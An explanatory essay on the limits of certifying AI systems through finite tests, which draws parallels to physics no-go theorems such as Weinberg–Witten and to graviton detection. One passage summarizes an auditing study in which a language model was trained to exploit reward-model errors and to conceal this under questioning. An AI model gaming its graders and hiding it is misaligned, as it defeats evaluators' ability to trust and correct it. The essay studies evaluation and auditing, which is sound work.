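# Can no-go theorems limit what finite AI tests can certify?

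## What does it mean to certify an AI system by testing, and what kinds of limit are there?

AI evaluation is the practice of running an AI system on chosen inputs and scoring its outputs. Developers publish the scores when they release a model, and regulators have begun to rely on them. Nobody can test every possible input, so the scores matter mostly as limited evidence about untested inputs. Some of the obstacles to getting better evidence are mathematical. A no-go theorem is a proof that a goal cannot be achieved under certain assumptions. The term comes from physics, where the Weinberg–Witten theorem, for example, rules out certain massless particles in any theory that meets its assumptions. Other obstacles are practical, and more time or money would remove them. People use the word "impossible" for both, which makes it hard to tell whether closing a gap in AI testing requires more time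 and money or a different kind of evidence.

People often claim that a model is safe because it passed, say, 10,000 safety prompts. This extends an observation about those prompts to every prompt the model will ever receive. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) lists three conditions for this inference. The sample must be large enough to detect the failures that matter, the test prompts must represent the prompts people will send in actual use, and a pass must reflect a lasting property of the model. The third condition can fail if the model has only learned to refuse the wordings that appear in tests.

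Sample size alone is a serious obstacle to certification, even when the other conditions hold. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 10,000, and it is tested on 10,000 prompts drawn independently and at random from those it receives in use. The chance that the test records no failures is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or 36.8%. By Kaur's figures, a model that fails on one prompt in 100,000 passes the same test without a recorded failure 90.5% of the time. A model that failed on one prompt in 1,000 would almost certainly have failed at least once, so a clean run does support a claim about how common failures are, but not the much larger claim that the model is safe.

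### From a score to a certificate

An evaluation suite is a finite set of tests with a rule for scoring the results. A typical example is AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the engineering consortium MLCommons. Its official English-language test uses 12,000 private prompts across twelve hazard categories, and a group of specially tuned AI models judges which responses violate the written standard. The top grade, "Excellent", requires a violation rate under 0.1%, so a system could violate the standard on eleven of the 12,000 prompts and still earn it. MLCommons warns on its results page, *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, that its tests "only have negative predictive power", which means they can reveal problems but can't show that a system has none.

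Certifying a system, unlike scoring it, means justifying a claim about its behaviour beyond the tests already run, with a stated probability of error. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *New Report* on evaluation statistics drew a similar distinction between benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider population, because the choice of questions adds uncertainty.

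Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, define this formally. Their smallest unit is an item, such as a single prompt. A task is a source of items together with a judge that scores each response. A task family is all the tasks the claim covers. For a claim about addition, each pair of whole numbers is a task, and the family contains every pair. A capability is a summary of how the system performs across the family, including on untested tasks, such as a list of the average score on each task or the score on the worst task.

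The evaluator sends the system a finite number of queries, possibly choosing each in the light of earlier answers, and produces an estimate of the capability. Two numbers describe how good the estimate has to be. The error ε is how far the estimate may lie from the truth. The failure probability δ is how often the procedure may miss by more than that. In symbols, if C(f) is the true capability of a system f and Ĉ is the estimate, the requirement is

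Pr(|Ĉ − C(f)| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ, for every system f in the class under consideration.

δ is the maximum probability that the testing procedure gives a misleading estimate, not the rate at which the AI system fails. With δ = 0.05, an evaluator who repeated the whole test many times would get a misleading estimate in at most one run in twenty. This limit must hold "for every system" because the evaluator does not know in advance whether the system being tested is well-behaved. A procedure that works only for well-behaved systems therefore does not meet the definition.

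### Three kinds of claim

How much a test suite can certify depends on the claim. An average-case claim concerns how often something happens when inputs come from a given distribution. A worst-case claim concerns every input, as in "it never gives instructions for making a nerve agent". Other claims are about a hidden property of the system, such as its aims.

A simple example shows how much these differ. Suppose a chatbot can receive only a million different prompts, and users send each of them equally often. An evaluator draws 10,000 at random and gets 10,000 safe answers. If 300 or more of the million prompts led to harmful answers, the chance of drawing none of them would be under 5%. The evaluator therefore has a respectable average-case certificate that, with 95% confidence, the failure rate is below 0.03%.

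The same answers do not support the claim that the chatbot never fails. A chatbot with exactly one bad prompt among the million passes this test about 99% of the time, so the evaluator would probably see the same result with one bad prompt as with none. If the chatbot always answers a given prompt the same way, running all million prompts would show whether it ever fails.

Even testing every prompt on the list would not establish a chatbot's aims. Suppose two chatbots give identical answers to every prompt. One aims to avoid harm, and the other aims at high scores, but on these prompts the safe answer always scores highest. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, describes this as a problem of identifiability. A hidden property is identifiable if the available data could, in principle, single it out, which is impossible when two different hypotheses about it predict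 exactly the same data. The difference in aims matters because no real chatbot has a closed list of prompts, and the two systems may answer differently on the first prompt outside the tested list.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that even an agent's complete policy, meaning what it does in every situation, is compatible with any reward function, or set of goals. This holds if the observer can freely choose the planner, which is the account of how the agent turns goals into actions. The proof is to pick a planner that ignores the goals and outputs the observed policy. Preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem, because a sensible planner pursuing a goal and a perverse planner pursuing the opposite goal produce the same behaviour, and the two explanations are about equally simple.

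The result only covers observers who assume nothing about the agent's rationality. An observer who knows that the agent plans optimally can identify its reward function, except for its scale, by watching it in enough different environments. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this knowledge has to come from somewhere other than the observations.

What tests can show also depends on what counts as an aim. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, defines a model as having an objective if it behaves consistently with pursuing it across a wide variety of settings, including settings absent from training. On that definition an aim is a broad pattern of behaviour, so tests can provide evidence of it. The researchers trained a language model to do whatever it believed reward models, the automatic graders in its training, would rate highly, and to conceal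 this under questioning. They taught it about 52 fictional grader errors and trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also exploited the other five, which is good evidence of a general objective. But the researchers knew what to look for because they had trained the objective into the model.

### What the evaluator can see

Marks and colleagues gave the model to four teams who did not know about the objective, to see whether they could discover it. Three teams had access to the model and its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send prompts and read replies, and it did not find the objective, according to a summary by the United Nations University (UNU). This is weak evidence because only one team worked under that restriction. All three successful teams also relied on a small set of revealing training documents, so the game does not show what they could have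 learned by examining the inside of the model without those documents.

The fourth team was doing black-box testing, in which the evaluator chooses inputs and sees only outputs. In white-box testing, the evaluator can also examine the code, the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or the internal activity. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, place grey-box access between the two, with a partial view of the internals, such as the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words. The borders are not quite settled, since Charnock and colleagues say a black-box evaluator may sometimes read the model's written reasoning, whereas *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) classes access to that reasoning as grey-box. It also has a separate category, "outside-the-box", for information such as training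 data and source code. Both papers say outside evaluators are often restricted to black-box access, so the black-box assumption in many proofs fairly describes current practice, although a developer can choose to grant more access.

### Three kinds of limit

A theorem-like limit is one that no number of tests can lift while its assumptions hold. A lower bound on tests is a theorem giving the smallest number of tests that could support a claim. A resource-bound limit is one that more time, money, computing power or better engineering would lift. An evaluator can distinguish these by asking whether unlimited tests, meaning any finite number the evaluator chooses, would lift the limit, and whether dropping an assumption would lift it.

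| Kind of limit | Would unlimited tests lift it? | Would dropping an assumption lift it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem-like limit | No | Yes | Showing that an unknown system adds every pair of whole numbers correctly |
| Lower bound on tests | Yes, once the evaluator reaches the number | Often, or it reduces the number | Measuring failure rates in many unrelated environments |
| Resource-bound limit | Yes, or better tools would | There is no theorem, so there is no assumption to drop | An outside evaluator with less than a week of access |

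The addition example is theorem-like because there are infinitely many pairs of whole numbers. After any finite number of correct sums, some other system gives the same answers on the tested pairs and wrong ones elsewhere. The proof assumes that the system could be any system at all, so its conclusion may no longer hold if the evaluator knows something about the system. In an example from Wu and colleagues, the system takes a string of bits, and the evaluator knows that it computes a parity function, which reports whether the number of ones in some fixed set of positions is odd or even. Any wrong parity function disagrees with the right one on exactly half of all inputs, so twenty random tests would expose it with a probability above 99.9999%. Passing those tests is therefore strong evidence that the system is right everywhere, but nobody knows a comparably useful fact about a large language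 model.

Some proofs rest on hidden assumptions, which are premises that the proof needs but the theorem does not state. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) surveys dozens of results and finds that some are too specific, or rest on implicit assumptions that limit their application. It sorts the results by mechanism, and part of its scheme parallels the table. The "indistinguishability" category covers cases where different causes produce the same data and more data cannot help, and the "intractability" category covers limits of memory and computing power.

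Lower bounds on the number of tests fit neither extreme. Wu and colleagues prove one for an evaluator who wants to estimate a system's failure rate in each of m environments to within ε. In the worst case, the environments are unrelated and the evaluator needs on the order of m/ε² tests. Each environment is like a coin with a slight bias of about ε, and telling which way it leans takes about 1/ε² tosses. If there are too few tosses in total, at least one coin gets too few, however the evaluator divides them. With 100 environments and an error of one percentage point, the bound is a million tests, up to a constant factor.

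No testing method can succeed with fewer tests than that while the assumptions hold, so in this respect the result is like a no-go theorem. But the theorem only sets how many tests are needed, and an evaluator who can run a million tests has no further problem. If the environments overlap, so that one test is informative about several of them, fewer tests are needed, and in favourable cases the number grows only with the logarithm of m. The number can also be impractically large. For logic circuits, Wu and colleagues prove a worst-case bound that grows exponentially with input length.

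In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) show how much an assumption can reduce the testing needed for certification. They ask how many clean results would certify that an AI agent has at most probability ε of completing a chain of dangerous steps within a fixed number of attempts. The evaluator tests each step separately from a prepared starting point. If the chain has five steps and any failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the number of clean results needed grows only with the fifth root of 1/ε when ε is small. This slow growth depends on the assumption that the agent is no more likely to succeed at any step in deployment than in the audit, which the audit does not test.

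Evaluators often complain most about limits that come from a lack of resources. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to examine Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks on chatbots with which test prompts could be compared. Neither limit follows from a theorem. A developer could give evaluators a month, and someone could assemble the collection.

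A single result can combine several kinds of limit, and calling it an "impossibility" can hide this. Kaur's impossibility theorem assumes at most 100,000 independent trials. For a harm rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000, observing no cases in those trials cannot even double the odds that the true rate is half as high. The relation between rarity and sample size sets a lower bound on the number of tests needed, and it holds for any laboratory. The ceiling of 100,000 trials is an assumption about budgets, and with a million trials the threshold drops to about 1.4 in a million.

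## How does a no-go theorem in physics work, and how can it be avoided?

A no-go theorem rules something out only if its assumptions hold, and it can take decades to find out what those assumptions are. This has happened several times in physics. In 1980 Steven Weinberg and Edward Witten published a proof that certain massless particles cannot exist. According to Jenkins (2008), in *Topics in Theoretical Particle Physics and Cosmology Beyond the Standard Model*, they wanted to rule out theories in which gravity emerges from something more basic. Such theories were attractive because the usual way of turning a classical theory into a quantum one breaks down for gravity at high energies. If the particles of gravity were composites that exist only at low energies, the breakdown might not matter.

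### What Weinberg and Witten proved

Quantum field theory describes a force as an exchange of particles. Photons carry electromagnetism, gluons carry the strong force that binds quarks together, and gravitons would carry gravity, though nobody has detected one. Every kind of particle has a spin, a fixed amount of built-in angular momentum that comes in whole or half units. Electrons have spin 1/2, photons and gluons have spin 1, and gravitons would have spin 2.

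Helicity is the component of a particle's spin along its direction of motion. A massless particle always travels at the speed of light, so no observer can overtake it and see it going the other way. All observers therefore agree on its helicity, which is either +j or −j for a massless particle of spin j.

The stress-energy tensor is a four-by-four table, defined at every point in space and time, that describes how much energy and momentum are there and how they flow. It is conserved if energy and momentum can move but are never created or destroyed. It is Lorentz-covariant if observers moving at different speeds can convert one another's tables using the standard rules of special relativity. A conserved current describes the amount and flow of a charge, such as electric charge, with four entries instead of sixteen.

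Weinberg and Witten proved two things about relativistic quantum field theories:

- If a theory has a conserved, Lorentz-covariant current, none of its massless particles with spin above 1/2 can carry the corresponding charge.
- If a theory has a conserved, Lorentz-covariant stress-energy tensor, none of its massless particles with spin above 1 can carry the energy and momentum that the tensor measures.

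A particle must have energy and momentum, so the result about energy seems to rule out gravitons in any such theory. The result applies to both composite and elementary particles, and a larger accelerator or faster computer would not change it.

### The proof

The proof works out one quantity in two ways and gets incompatible answers. The quantity is the matrix element

⟨p′, h| T^{μν} |p, h⟩.

Here |p, h⟩ is the state of a single massless particle with momentum p and helicity h, and |p′, h⟩ is the same kind of particle with momentum p′. T^{μν} is the stress-energy tensor, and the labels μ and ν pick out one of its sixteen entries. When p′ and p are nearly equal, the matrix element measures the energy and momentum that the particle carries. Adding up the energy density over all of space has to give the particle's energy E, and this fixes the limit:

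⟨p′, h| T^{μν} |p, h⟩ → p^μ p^ν / (E(2π)³) as p′ → p.

The factor (2π)³ is a matter of convention. For the entry that records energy density, the right-hand side is E/(2π)³, which is not zero.

Now suppose the two momenta point in different directions, with an angle θ between them. The relativistic square of their sum is 2|p||p′|(1 − cos θ), which is positive, as it would be for a particle with mass. An observer can always catch up with such a particle, so there is a frame of reference in which the total momentum is zero and the two momenta are equal in size and opposite in direction.

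In that frame, rotating everything by an angle φ about the line of motion changes a state with definite helicity only by a phase, a complex number of size 1. The phase is e^{ihφ} for the particle moving one way along the line and e^{−ihφ} for the particle moving the other way. One of the two states enters the matrix element as a complex conjugate, which flips the sign of the exponent in its phase, so the rotation multiplies the matrix element by e^{2ihφ}.

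Ordinary geometry gives a second description of the same rotation. An arrow pointing along the axis doesn't move, and an arrow pointing across it turns by φ. Each of the labels μ and ν can therefore contribute a phase of φ, −φ or nothing, so together they can contribute at most 2φ. The two descriptions must agree at every angle. If h is greater than 1, then 2h is greater than 2, and they agree only if the matrix element is zero.

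A graviton has helicity h = 2, so a rotation by φ = 45 degrees gives a phase of 4 × 45 = 180 degrees, and the matrix element has to change sign. But the entries of the tensor, suitably combined, can turn only by 0, 45 or 90 degrees in either direction. The matrix element can meet both conditions only if it is zero. This conflict doesn't arise for a photon, because its helicity of 1 gives a phase of 2φ, and some combinations of the tensor's entries also turn by 2φ.

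The matrix element is therefore zero at any nonzero angle between the momenta, so it stays zero as they come together. But it should approach p^μ p^ν/(E(2π)³), and this contradiction rules out the particle. The proof for charges is the same, except that a current has only one label and can supply a phase of at most φ, so the contradiction arises for any spin above 1/2.

### The premises and the ways round them

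The part of the proof that concerns gravitons uses the following premises:

- The particle has no mass.
- Special relativity holds for the particle as well as for everything else in the theory.
- The theory has a stress-energy tensor, and the tensor is conserved.
- The tensor is Lorentz-covariant.
- The particle carries energy and momentum as measured by that tensor.

Most known force carriers do not conflict with the theorem. Photons have no electric charge and a spin of only 1, and the W and Z particles, which carry the weak nuclear force, have mass. Gluons are massless, have spin 1 and carry the "colour" charge of the strong force, but they are exempt because their theory is a gauge theory, in which several mathematical descriptions correspond to the same physical situation. Jenkins explains that, as a result, no version of the current satisfies all the theorem's premises. One version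 does not depend on the choice of description, but it is not conserved in the sense that the proof needs, and it is zero for gluons on their own. Another is conserved and includes the gluons' charge, but it depends on the description and so is not Lorentz-covariant.

General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, avoids the theorem in the same way. Its redundancy is the freedom to choose coordinates. One stress-energy tensor is covariant but leaves out the energy of gravity itself. The conserved quantity that includes this energy is not a true tensor, because someone in free fall feels no gravity nearby, so observers cannot agree on how much gravitational energy there is at a given point. Bekaert, Boulanger and Sundell (2010), in *How higher-spin gravity surpasses the spin two barrier*, interpret the theorem as proof that gravitational energy cannot be assigned to a particular place, which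 still allows gravitons to interact with matter and with one another.

Jenkins (2009), in *Constraints on emergent gravity*, sorts theories that contain gravitons into four kinds, according to how they get round the theorem.

| Way round | Example | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| The theory has no stress-energy tensor | The basic form of string theory | A standard tool of field theory is missing |
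| The tensor is not Lorentz-covariant | General relativity | The redundancy has to be there from the start, so gravity does not emerge from anything else |
| The graviton moves in a different spacetime | Gauge/gravity duality | Spacetime has to emerge along with gravity |
| The graviton does not obey special relativity | Models based on the physics of materials | Gravity may no longer act on all forms of energy alike |

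String theory lacks a stress-energy tensor because the usual definition fails there. Physicists usually define the tensor by how a theory's action, the quantity from which they derive its equations, responds to an arbitrary small change in the shape of spacetime. String theory is consistent only in spacetimes that satisfy certain equations, which rules out arbitrary changes.

The idea of non-relativistic gravitons comes from an analogy with solids and liquids, where the collective motion of many particles can behave like a new kind of particle. In 2001 Shou-Cheng Zhang and Jiangping Hu described a four-dimensional sphere filled with interacting particles, in which massless excitations of spin 1, 2 and higher appear. The theorem does not apply because the sphere's contents have a state of rest, which special relativity does not allow for empty space.

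Jenkins estimates how large the departure from relativity would have to be. In an interaction with energy μ, a graviton typically carries an energy of about μ²/M, where M is the Planck mass, a very large mass that reflects how weak gravity is. Under the theorem, the graviton can carry only a fraction L of μ, where L is the share of gravitational energy that breaks the rules of relativity. Setting μ²/M equal to Lμ gives L ≈ μ/M, which is tiny at ordinary energies and grows with energy.

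Observations limit this way of avoiding the theorem. If gravitons were slower than light, particles moving faster than gravitons would lose energy by emitting gravitational radiation. Cosmic rays reach Earth with very high energies, so gravitons can be slower than light by at most about one part in 10¹⁵. Gravitons faster than light would avoid this limit, but only if relativity fails altogether at high energies. Jenkins concludes that such theories have significant drawbacks but are not necessarily excluded.

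### The assumption that went unnoticed

Horowitz and Polchinski, in *Gauge/gravity duality*, ask whether a graviton could be a composite of two gauge bosons, the spin-1 particles of a gauge theory. Two spin-1 particles can combine to give the graviton's spin of 2. But a gauge theory has a conserved, Lorentz-covariant stress-energy tensor, so the Weinberg–Witten theorem seems to exclude the idea. They reply that the theorem has a hidden assumption, which is not among the five premises and seems "so trivial as to escape notice". The assumption is that the composite graviton moves in the same spacetime as its component gauge bosons.

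Black holes gave physicists a reason to doubt this assumption. A black hole's entropy, roughly a count of its possible internal states, grows with its surface area, not its volume. McGreevy (2009), in *Holographic duality with a view toward many-body physics*, gives the argument that nothing else of the same size can have more entropy. Suppose a region held more entropy than the largest black hole that fits inside it. Adding matter could turn the region's contents into that black hole, and the total entropy would fall, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. A theory of gravity in a region therefore has about as many possible states as an ordinary theory on the region's boundary, which has one dimension fewer.

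This suggests that a gauge theory in four dimensions (three of space and one of time) could contain gravity in five. Polchinski (2010) illustrates this in *Introduction to Gauge/Gravity Duality* with a pair of gluons. Four coordinates give the position of the pair's centre in space and time, and the distance between the two gluons behaves like a fifth coordinate. In the five-dimensional description, the pair looks like a single graviton.

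Juan Maldacena proposed a precise version in a paper published in 1998. He conjectured that a particular four-dimensional gauge theory is the same theory as a string theory in a curved five-dimensional spacetime, called anti-de Sitter space, combined with a five-dimensional sphere. Ordinary gravity is an accurate description when the gauge theory has many fields that interact very strongly. Polchinski says that most dualities of this kind, in which two apparently different theories describe one system, have no explicit derivation and rest on plausibility arguments and many tests. For example, the two sides of Maldacena's duality have the same symmetries, and their spectra of supersymmetric states match.

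The duality avoids the theorem because Weinberg and Witten's proof covers only massless particles whose momentum has four components. A graviton in five dimensions has a fifth component of momentum, so the proof does not apply to it. The proof, published in 1980, is still valid, so Polchinski overstates the problem when he writes that the theorem is "indeed wrong". The mistake was to infer from the theorem that nobody can make a graviton out of gauge bosons. McGreevy calls the loophole "blindingly obvious in retrospect", although Maldacena's paper came about eighteen years after the theorem.

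### Supersymmetry and hidden variables

Hidden assumptions can also lie in the choice of mathematics. In the 1960s, particle physicists wanted to merge two kinds of symmetry. A symmetry is a change that leaves the laws of physics the same. Spacetime symmetries include rotations and shifts in position, while internal symmetries exchange one kind of particle for another. Exchanging protons and neutrons, for example, does not change how the strong force acts. According to *No-Go Theorems* (Dardashti, 2021), physicists hoped the merger would explain why neutrons are slightly heavier than protons and place particles of different spins in one family. A symmetry called SU(6) had already united eight particles of spin 1/2 and ten of spin 3/2 into a family of 56 states, but only in a theory that ignored relativity.

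Attempts at a relativistic version failed, and in 1967 Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula published a theorem that seemed to explain why. Two of its five conditions were that only finitely many types of particle have masses below any given value, and that particles scatter off one another at almost all energies. The theorem showed that, under these conditions, spacetime and internal symmetries can be combined only if applying one of each gives the same result in either order, and most work on merging them stopped.

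Between 1971 and 1974, three groups nevertheless found symmetries that mix the two kinds. These supersymmetries relate particles whose spins differ by half a unit. None of the groups was trying to evade the Coleman-Mandula theorem, and none of their original papers cited it. Coleman and Mandula had taken for granted that symmetries form a Lie algebra, in which two operations A and B combine through the difference AB − BA. This premise was not among their five stated conditions, and the three groups dropped it unknowingly. Supersymmetry uses a graded Lie algebra, in which some operations combine through the sum AB + BA instead. Mathematicians had introduced graded Lie algebras in the mid-1950s, more than ten years before the theorem.

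Polchinski traces the assumption to one step of the proof, where Coleman and Mandula diagonalise the symmetry operations, or rewrite each one as multiplication by ordinary numbers. This is impossible for an operation that gives zero when applied twice, as some supersymmetry operations do. Rudolf Haag, Jan Łopuszański and Martin Sohnius closed this gap by proving a wider theorem that allows for graded algebras. According to Bekaert and colleagues' summary, supersymmetry and its close relatives are the only symmetries that can mix with those of spacetime, and internal symmetries must still remain separate.

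Physicists have argued for much longer about a proof by John von Neumann. Quantum mechanics usually predicts only the probabilities of measurement results. Hidden variables are additional quantities that would determine each result in advance, so the probabilities would reflect only our ignorance, as they do for a tossed coin. In 1932 von Neumann claimed to have proved that no hidden variables could complete quantum mechanics. Three years later the mathematician and philosopher Grete Hermann objected that his premises included "a statement equivalent to the thesis to be proven".

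The disputed premise is that averages add. In quantum mechanics, the average of a sum A + B equals the average of A plus the average of B, even if no experiment can measure A and B together. Von Neumann required the same rule to hold in hypothetical states where hidden variables fix every value exactly. In suitable units, measuring an electron's spin along either of two perpendicular axes gives +1 or −1. Measuring the sum of these two quantities gives +√2 or −√2, but two values of +1 or −1 can only add up to 2, 0 or −2. No state with fixed values can obey the rule, so the premise excludes hidden variables from the start. A hidden-variable theory needs to satisfy the rule only on average, over many electrons.

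Hermann's objection had little effect. Dardashti quotes Josef Jauch and Constantin Piron, who did not know of it and in 1963 still called the proof a "rather decisive answer", eleven years after David Bohm had published a hidden-variable theory. In 1966 John Bell showed that the formal proof does not justify von Neumann's informal conclusion, and he later called the proof "foolish". Jeffrey Bub defended von Neumann in 2010, arguing that Bell had misconstrued the claim. On Bub's reading, von Neumann excluded only theories in which quantum probabilities describe values that the measured quantities already had, and Bohm's theory is not one of these. If Bub is right, the proof is sound but much narrower than its readers supposed. Many physicists had believed for thirty years that it ruled out every kind of hidden variable, and Bell and Bub agree that it does not.

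### What to give up

Dardashti uses these histories to work out a general scheme. A no-go theorem in physics combines up to five elements:

- **Goal:** what researchers want to achieve, such as merging two kinds of symmetry.
- **Physical assumptions:** claims about the world, such as the conservation of energy.
- **Mathematical structure:** the objects that represent those claims, such as Lie algebras, and the methods of proof.
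- **Framework:** the theory, model or branch of mathematics in which the proof takes place.
- **Background:** well-supported physics that the proof does not use but that its result has to agree with.

Not every theorem needs the background, but it matters in one that Lochlainn O'Raifeartaigh proved in 1965, two years before Coleman and Mandula proved theirs. His mathematics allowed some ways of merging the symmetries, but they had unacceptable physical consequences. In one case, the theory could no longer guarantee that the values of measurable quantities are real numbers.

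A no-go theorem shows that its elements contradict one another, but not which of them to reject. Researchers tend to reject the goal, because they have not achieved it yet and everything else looks like established science. Dardashti thinks this is often premature, especially when the mathematical structure might be at fault. Experiments can support the conservation of energy, but they cannot show that Lie algebras are the only way to represent a symmetry, and nobody can list all the alternatives. Dardashti therefore recommends treating no-go theorems at first as "go theorems", which show researchers what they could try to change. A theorem becomes strong evidence against its goal only after those changes have failed. Similarly, if a proof concludes that tests cannot certify some claim about an AI system, an evaluator can either give up on certifying it or question a premise of the proof.

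This is good advice, but in the two best-known escapes, physicists found the way round the theorem first and identified the hidden assumption afterwards. The discoverers of supersymmetry were working on other problems. Gauge/gravity duality came out of the study of black holes and string theory, and Horowitz and Polchinski admit that their route to it from the Weinberg–Witten theorem makes "liberal use of hindsight". Dardashti's main examples are also theorems that somebody did get round, so they are weak evidence of how often no-go theorems can be avoided.

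The theorem has directly guided some research, with mixed results. Jenkins moves from Weinberg and Witten's proof to models that deliberately abandon one of its premises by giving empty space a preferred state of rest. Per Kraus and Terry Tomboulis proposed such a model in 2002, but Jenkins argues that their mechanism for producing the preferred state does not work as described.

### What the theorem still excludes

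Dardashti counts the Weinberg–Witten theorem among those that physicists have circumvented, and mentions a "plethora" of counterexamples that includes massive gravity and string theory. But none of these contradicts the theorem, since each drops a premise. In massive gravity, for instance, the graviton is not massless. The theorem constrains theories that meet all its premises as much as it did in 1980, and many theories that physicists care about meet them.

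The theory of the strong force is one of them. The redundancy that exempts gluons involves only colour charge. Quarks also come in types called flavours, such as up and down, and the redundancy does not affect the currents that track flavour. The theorem applies in full to those currents, so quarks cannot form massless composites with flavour charge and a spin of 1 or more.

The theorem still rules out the simplest kind of composite graviton, a massless one that is made of gauge bosons, obeys special relativity and moves in the same spacetime as they do. An ordinary gauge theory in flat spacetime, such as the Standard Model of particle physics, has a stress-energy tensor that is conserved, Lorentz-covariant and independent of the choice of description, so it cannot avoid the theorem the way general relativity does.

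Witten later argued for a broader exclusion, saying in a 2005 lecture that no conventional theory of non-gravitational fields in flat spacetime will ever produce Einstein's gravity as a by-product. To show that something emerges at large scales, physicists divide space into small boxes and average over what happens inside them. General relativity allows any change of coordinates, and a general change spoils the definition of the boxes. Witten concluded that gravity can emerge only if spacetime emerges with it, as it does in gauge/gravity duality. Jenkins finds this plausible but points out that it goes beyond what Weinberg and Witten proved.

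Other physicists have extended the theorem. The 1980 version allows massless particles of spin 3 or more if, like gravitons, they lack a covariant stress-energy tensor. *Old and New No Go Theorems on Interacting Massless Particles* (2012) reviews arguments that, in flat spacetime, massless particles that interact with gravity can have a spin of at most 2. Bekaert and colleagues explain that this limit follows from two results. An older theorem of Weinberg's implies that anything interacting with ordinary matter must respond to gravity at low energies in the same way as matter does. The extended Weinberg–Witten theorem shows that massless particles with spin above 2 cannot respond in that way.

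The combined argument assumes, among other things, that spacetime is flat. Mikhail Vasiliev has constructed equations for interacting massless particles of high spin in spacetimes that are curved even when empty.

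## How does a practical impossibility differ from a theorem?

Whether anyone could ever detect a graviton is a separate question from whether a theory can make gravitons out of something else. Gravity acts so weakly on single particles that for decades most people who studied the question thought detection was hopeless. Some estimated how large and how well shielded a detector would have to be, and found the numbers absurd. The physicist Freeman Dyson proved that one design could never work, however well someone built it.

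### A detector as heavy as Jupiter

In *Can Gravitons Be Detected?*, Rothman and Boughn (2006) considered any experiment that uses standard physics in four dimensions and takes no longer than about the age of the universe. Their imagined detector is a huge ball of hydrogen in which a passing graviton would occasionally knock an electron out of an atom, as photons do in the photoelectric effect.

The chance of this depends on the cross-section, the effective target area an atom presents to a graviton, which is roughly 10⁻⁶⁶ square centimetres, some 10⁵⁰ times smaller than the atom itself. Adding atoms to the detector improves the odds, but it can't be much heavier than Jupiter, because gravity would crush its atoms. Rothman and Boughn imagined a detector of about that mass in close orbit around a neutron star, whose hot interior should emit gravitons. With a realistic lifetime for the star,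 they estimated about one detection a century. Their first estimate, about a million a year, assumed that the star could shine until it had radiated away its entire mass.

Even this assumes that the detector registers every freed electron. In a body as large as Jupiter, nearly all the electrons would stop before they reached a sensor. A honeycomb of silicon filled with hydrogen would shorten their path, but it would collapse under its own weight at about a hundredth of the Earth's mass, and a detector that small would catch too few gravitons.

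Neutrinos, almost massless particles emitted by stars, make detecting gravitons much harder still. A typical white dwarf, another possible source, emits 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ neutrinos for every graviton, and each neutrino is at least 10²⁰ times as likely to set off the detector. There would therefore be 10³³ to 10³⁴ neutrino events for every graviton event. Neutrinos usually travel light years through matter before they interact, so a shield would have to be even thicker than that, and it would collapse into a black hole.

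Rothman and Boughn found "no basic principle ruling out graviton detection", but predicted that "no one will ever detect one in our universe". They admitted that one could imagine filling the solar system with tiny detectors, or finding some other way to tell neutrinos from gravitons. Their prediction therefore rests on a survey of the sources and detectors they could think of.

### Mirrors that collapse into a black hole

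The LIGO observatories detect gravitational waves by bouncing light between mirrors and measuring tiny changes in the distance between them. In *Is a Graviton Detectable?*, Dyson asked whether a perfect version of LIGO could detect a single graviton.

The argument needs only a rough calculation. A lone graviton would change the distance between two mirrors by at most about the Planck length, ℓ = √(ħG/c³), or 10⁻³⁵ metres. Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant, G is the strength of gravity and c is the speed of light. The mirrors must therefore stay still to within ℓ while the measurement lasts. But fixing a mirror's position to within ℓ makes its momentum uncertain by about ħ/ℓ, so in a time T a mirror of mass M drifts by about ħT/(Mℓ). The drift stays below ℓ only if M is at least ħT/ℓ². If the mirrors are a distance D apart, light needs a time D/c to cross the gap, and the measurement can't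 be quicker than that. Putting T = D/c gives

M ≥ ħD/(cℓ²) = Dc²/G.

A mass M forms a black hole if it fits within a radius of 2GM/c². The inequality requires the distance D between the mirrors to be at most GM/c², so they would collapse into a black hole. At LIGO's separation of four kilometres, each mirror would need a mass nearly three times that of the Sun.

This calculation does not depend on temperature, laser power or money, so better engineering cannot change the result. The limit is one of principle, but it applies to only one detector design. Dyson examined two other kinds of detector that avoid the difficulty and left open whether they could work. In an essay, *How Incompatible Worldviews Can Coexist*, he nevertheless offered the hypothesis that single gravitons "may be unobservable by any conceivable apparatus". He based it on this one thought experiment, which is weak evidence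 for a claim about every possible apparatus.

### Taking one graviton from a strong wave

Tobar, Manikandan and colleagues (2024) proposed a different design in *Detecting single gravitons with quantum sensing*, using a solid metal bar that vibrates when a gravitational wave passes. The energy of such a vibration comes in equal steps, called phonons. The experimenters would cool one mode of vibration to its lowest energy, wait for a wave and watch for a jump of exactly one step. If energy is conserved, such a jump means the wave has lost one graviton.

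The bar is a much better target than an atom. Its cross-section is about GωML²/c³, where ω is the frequency of the wave, M the mass of the bar and L its length. Pikovski (2026) estimates in *Demystifying graviton detection* that this can be some 40 orders of magnitude larger than the cross-section of an electron in an atom. Rothman and Boughn derived essentially the same formula in 2006 for two balls on a spring, then put in the mass of an electron and the size of an atom.

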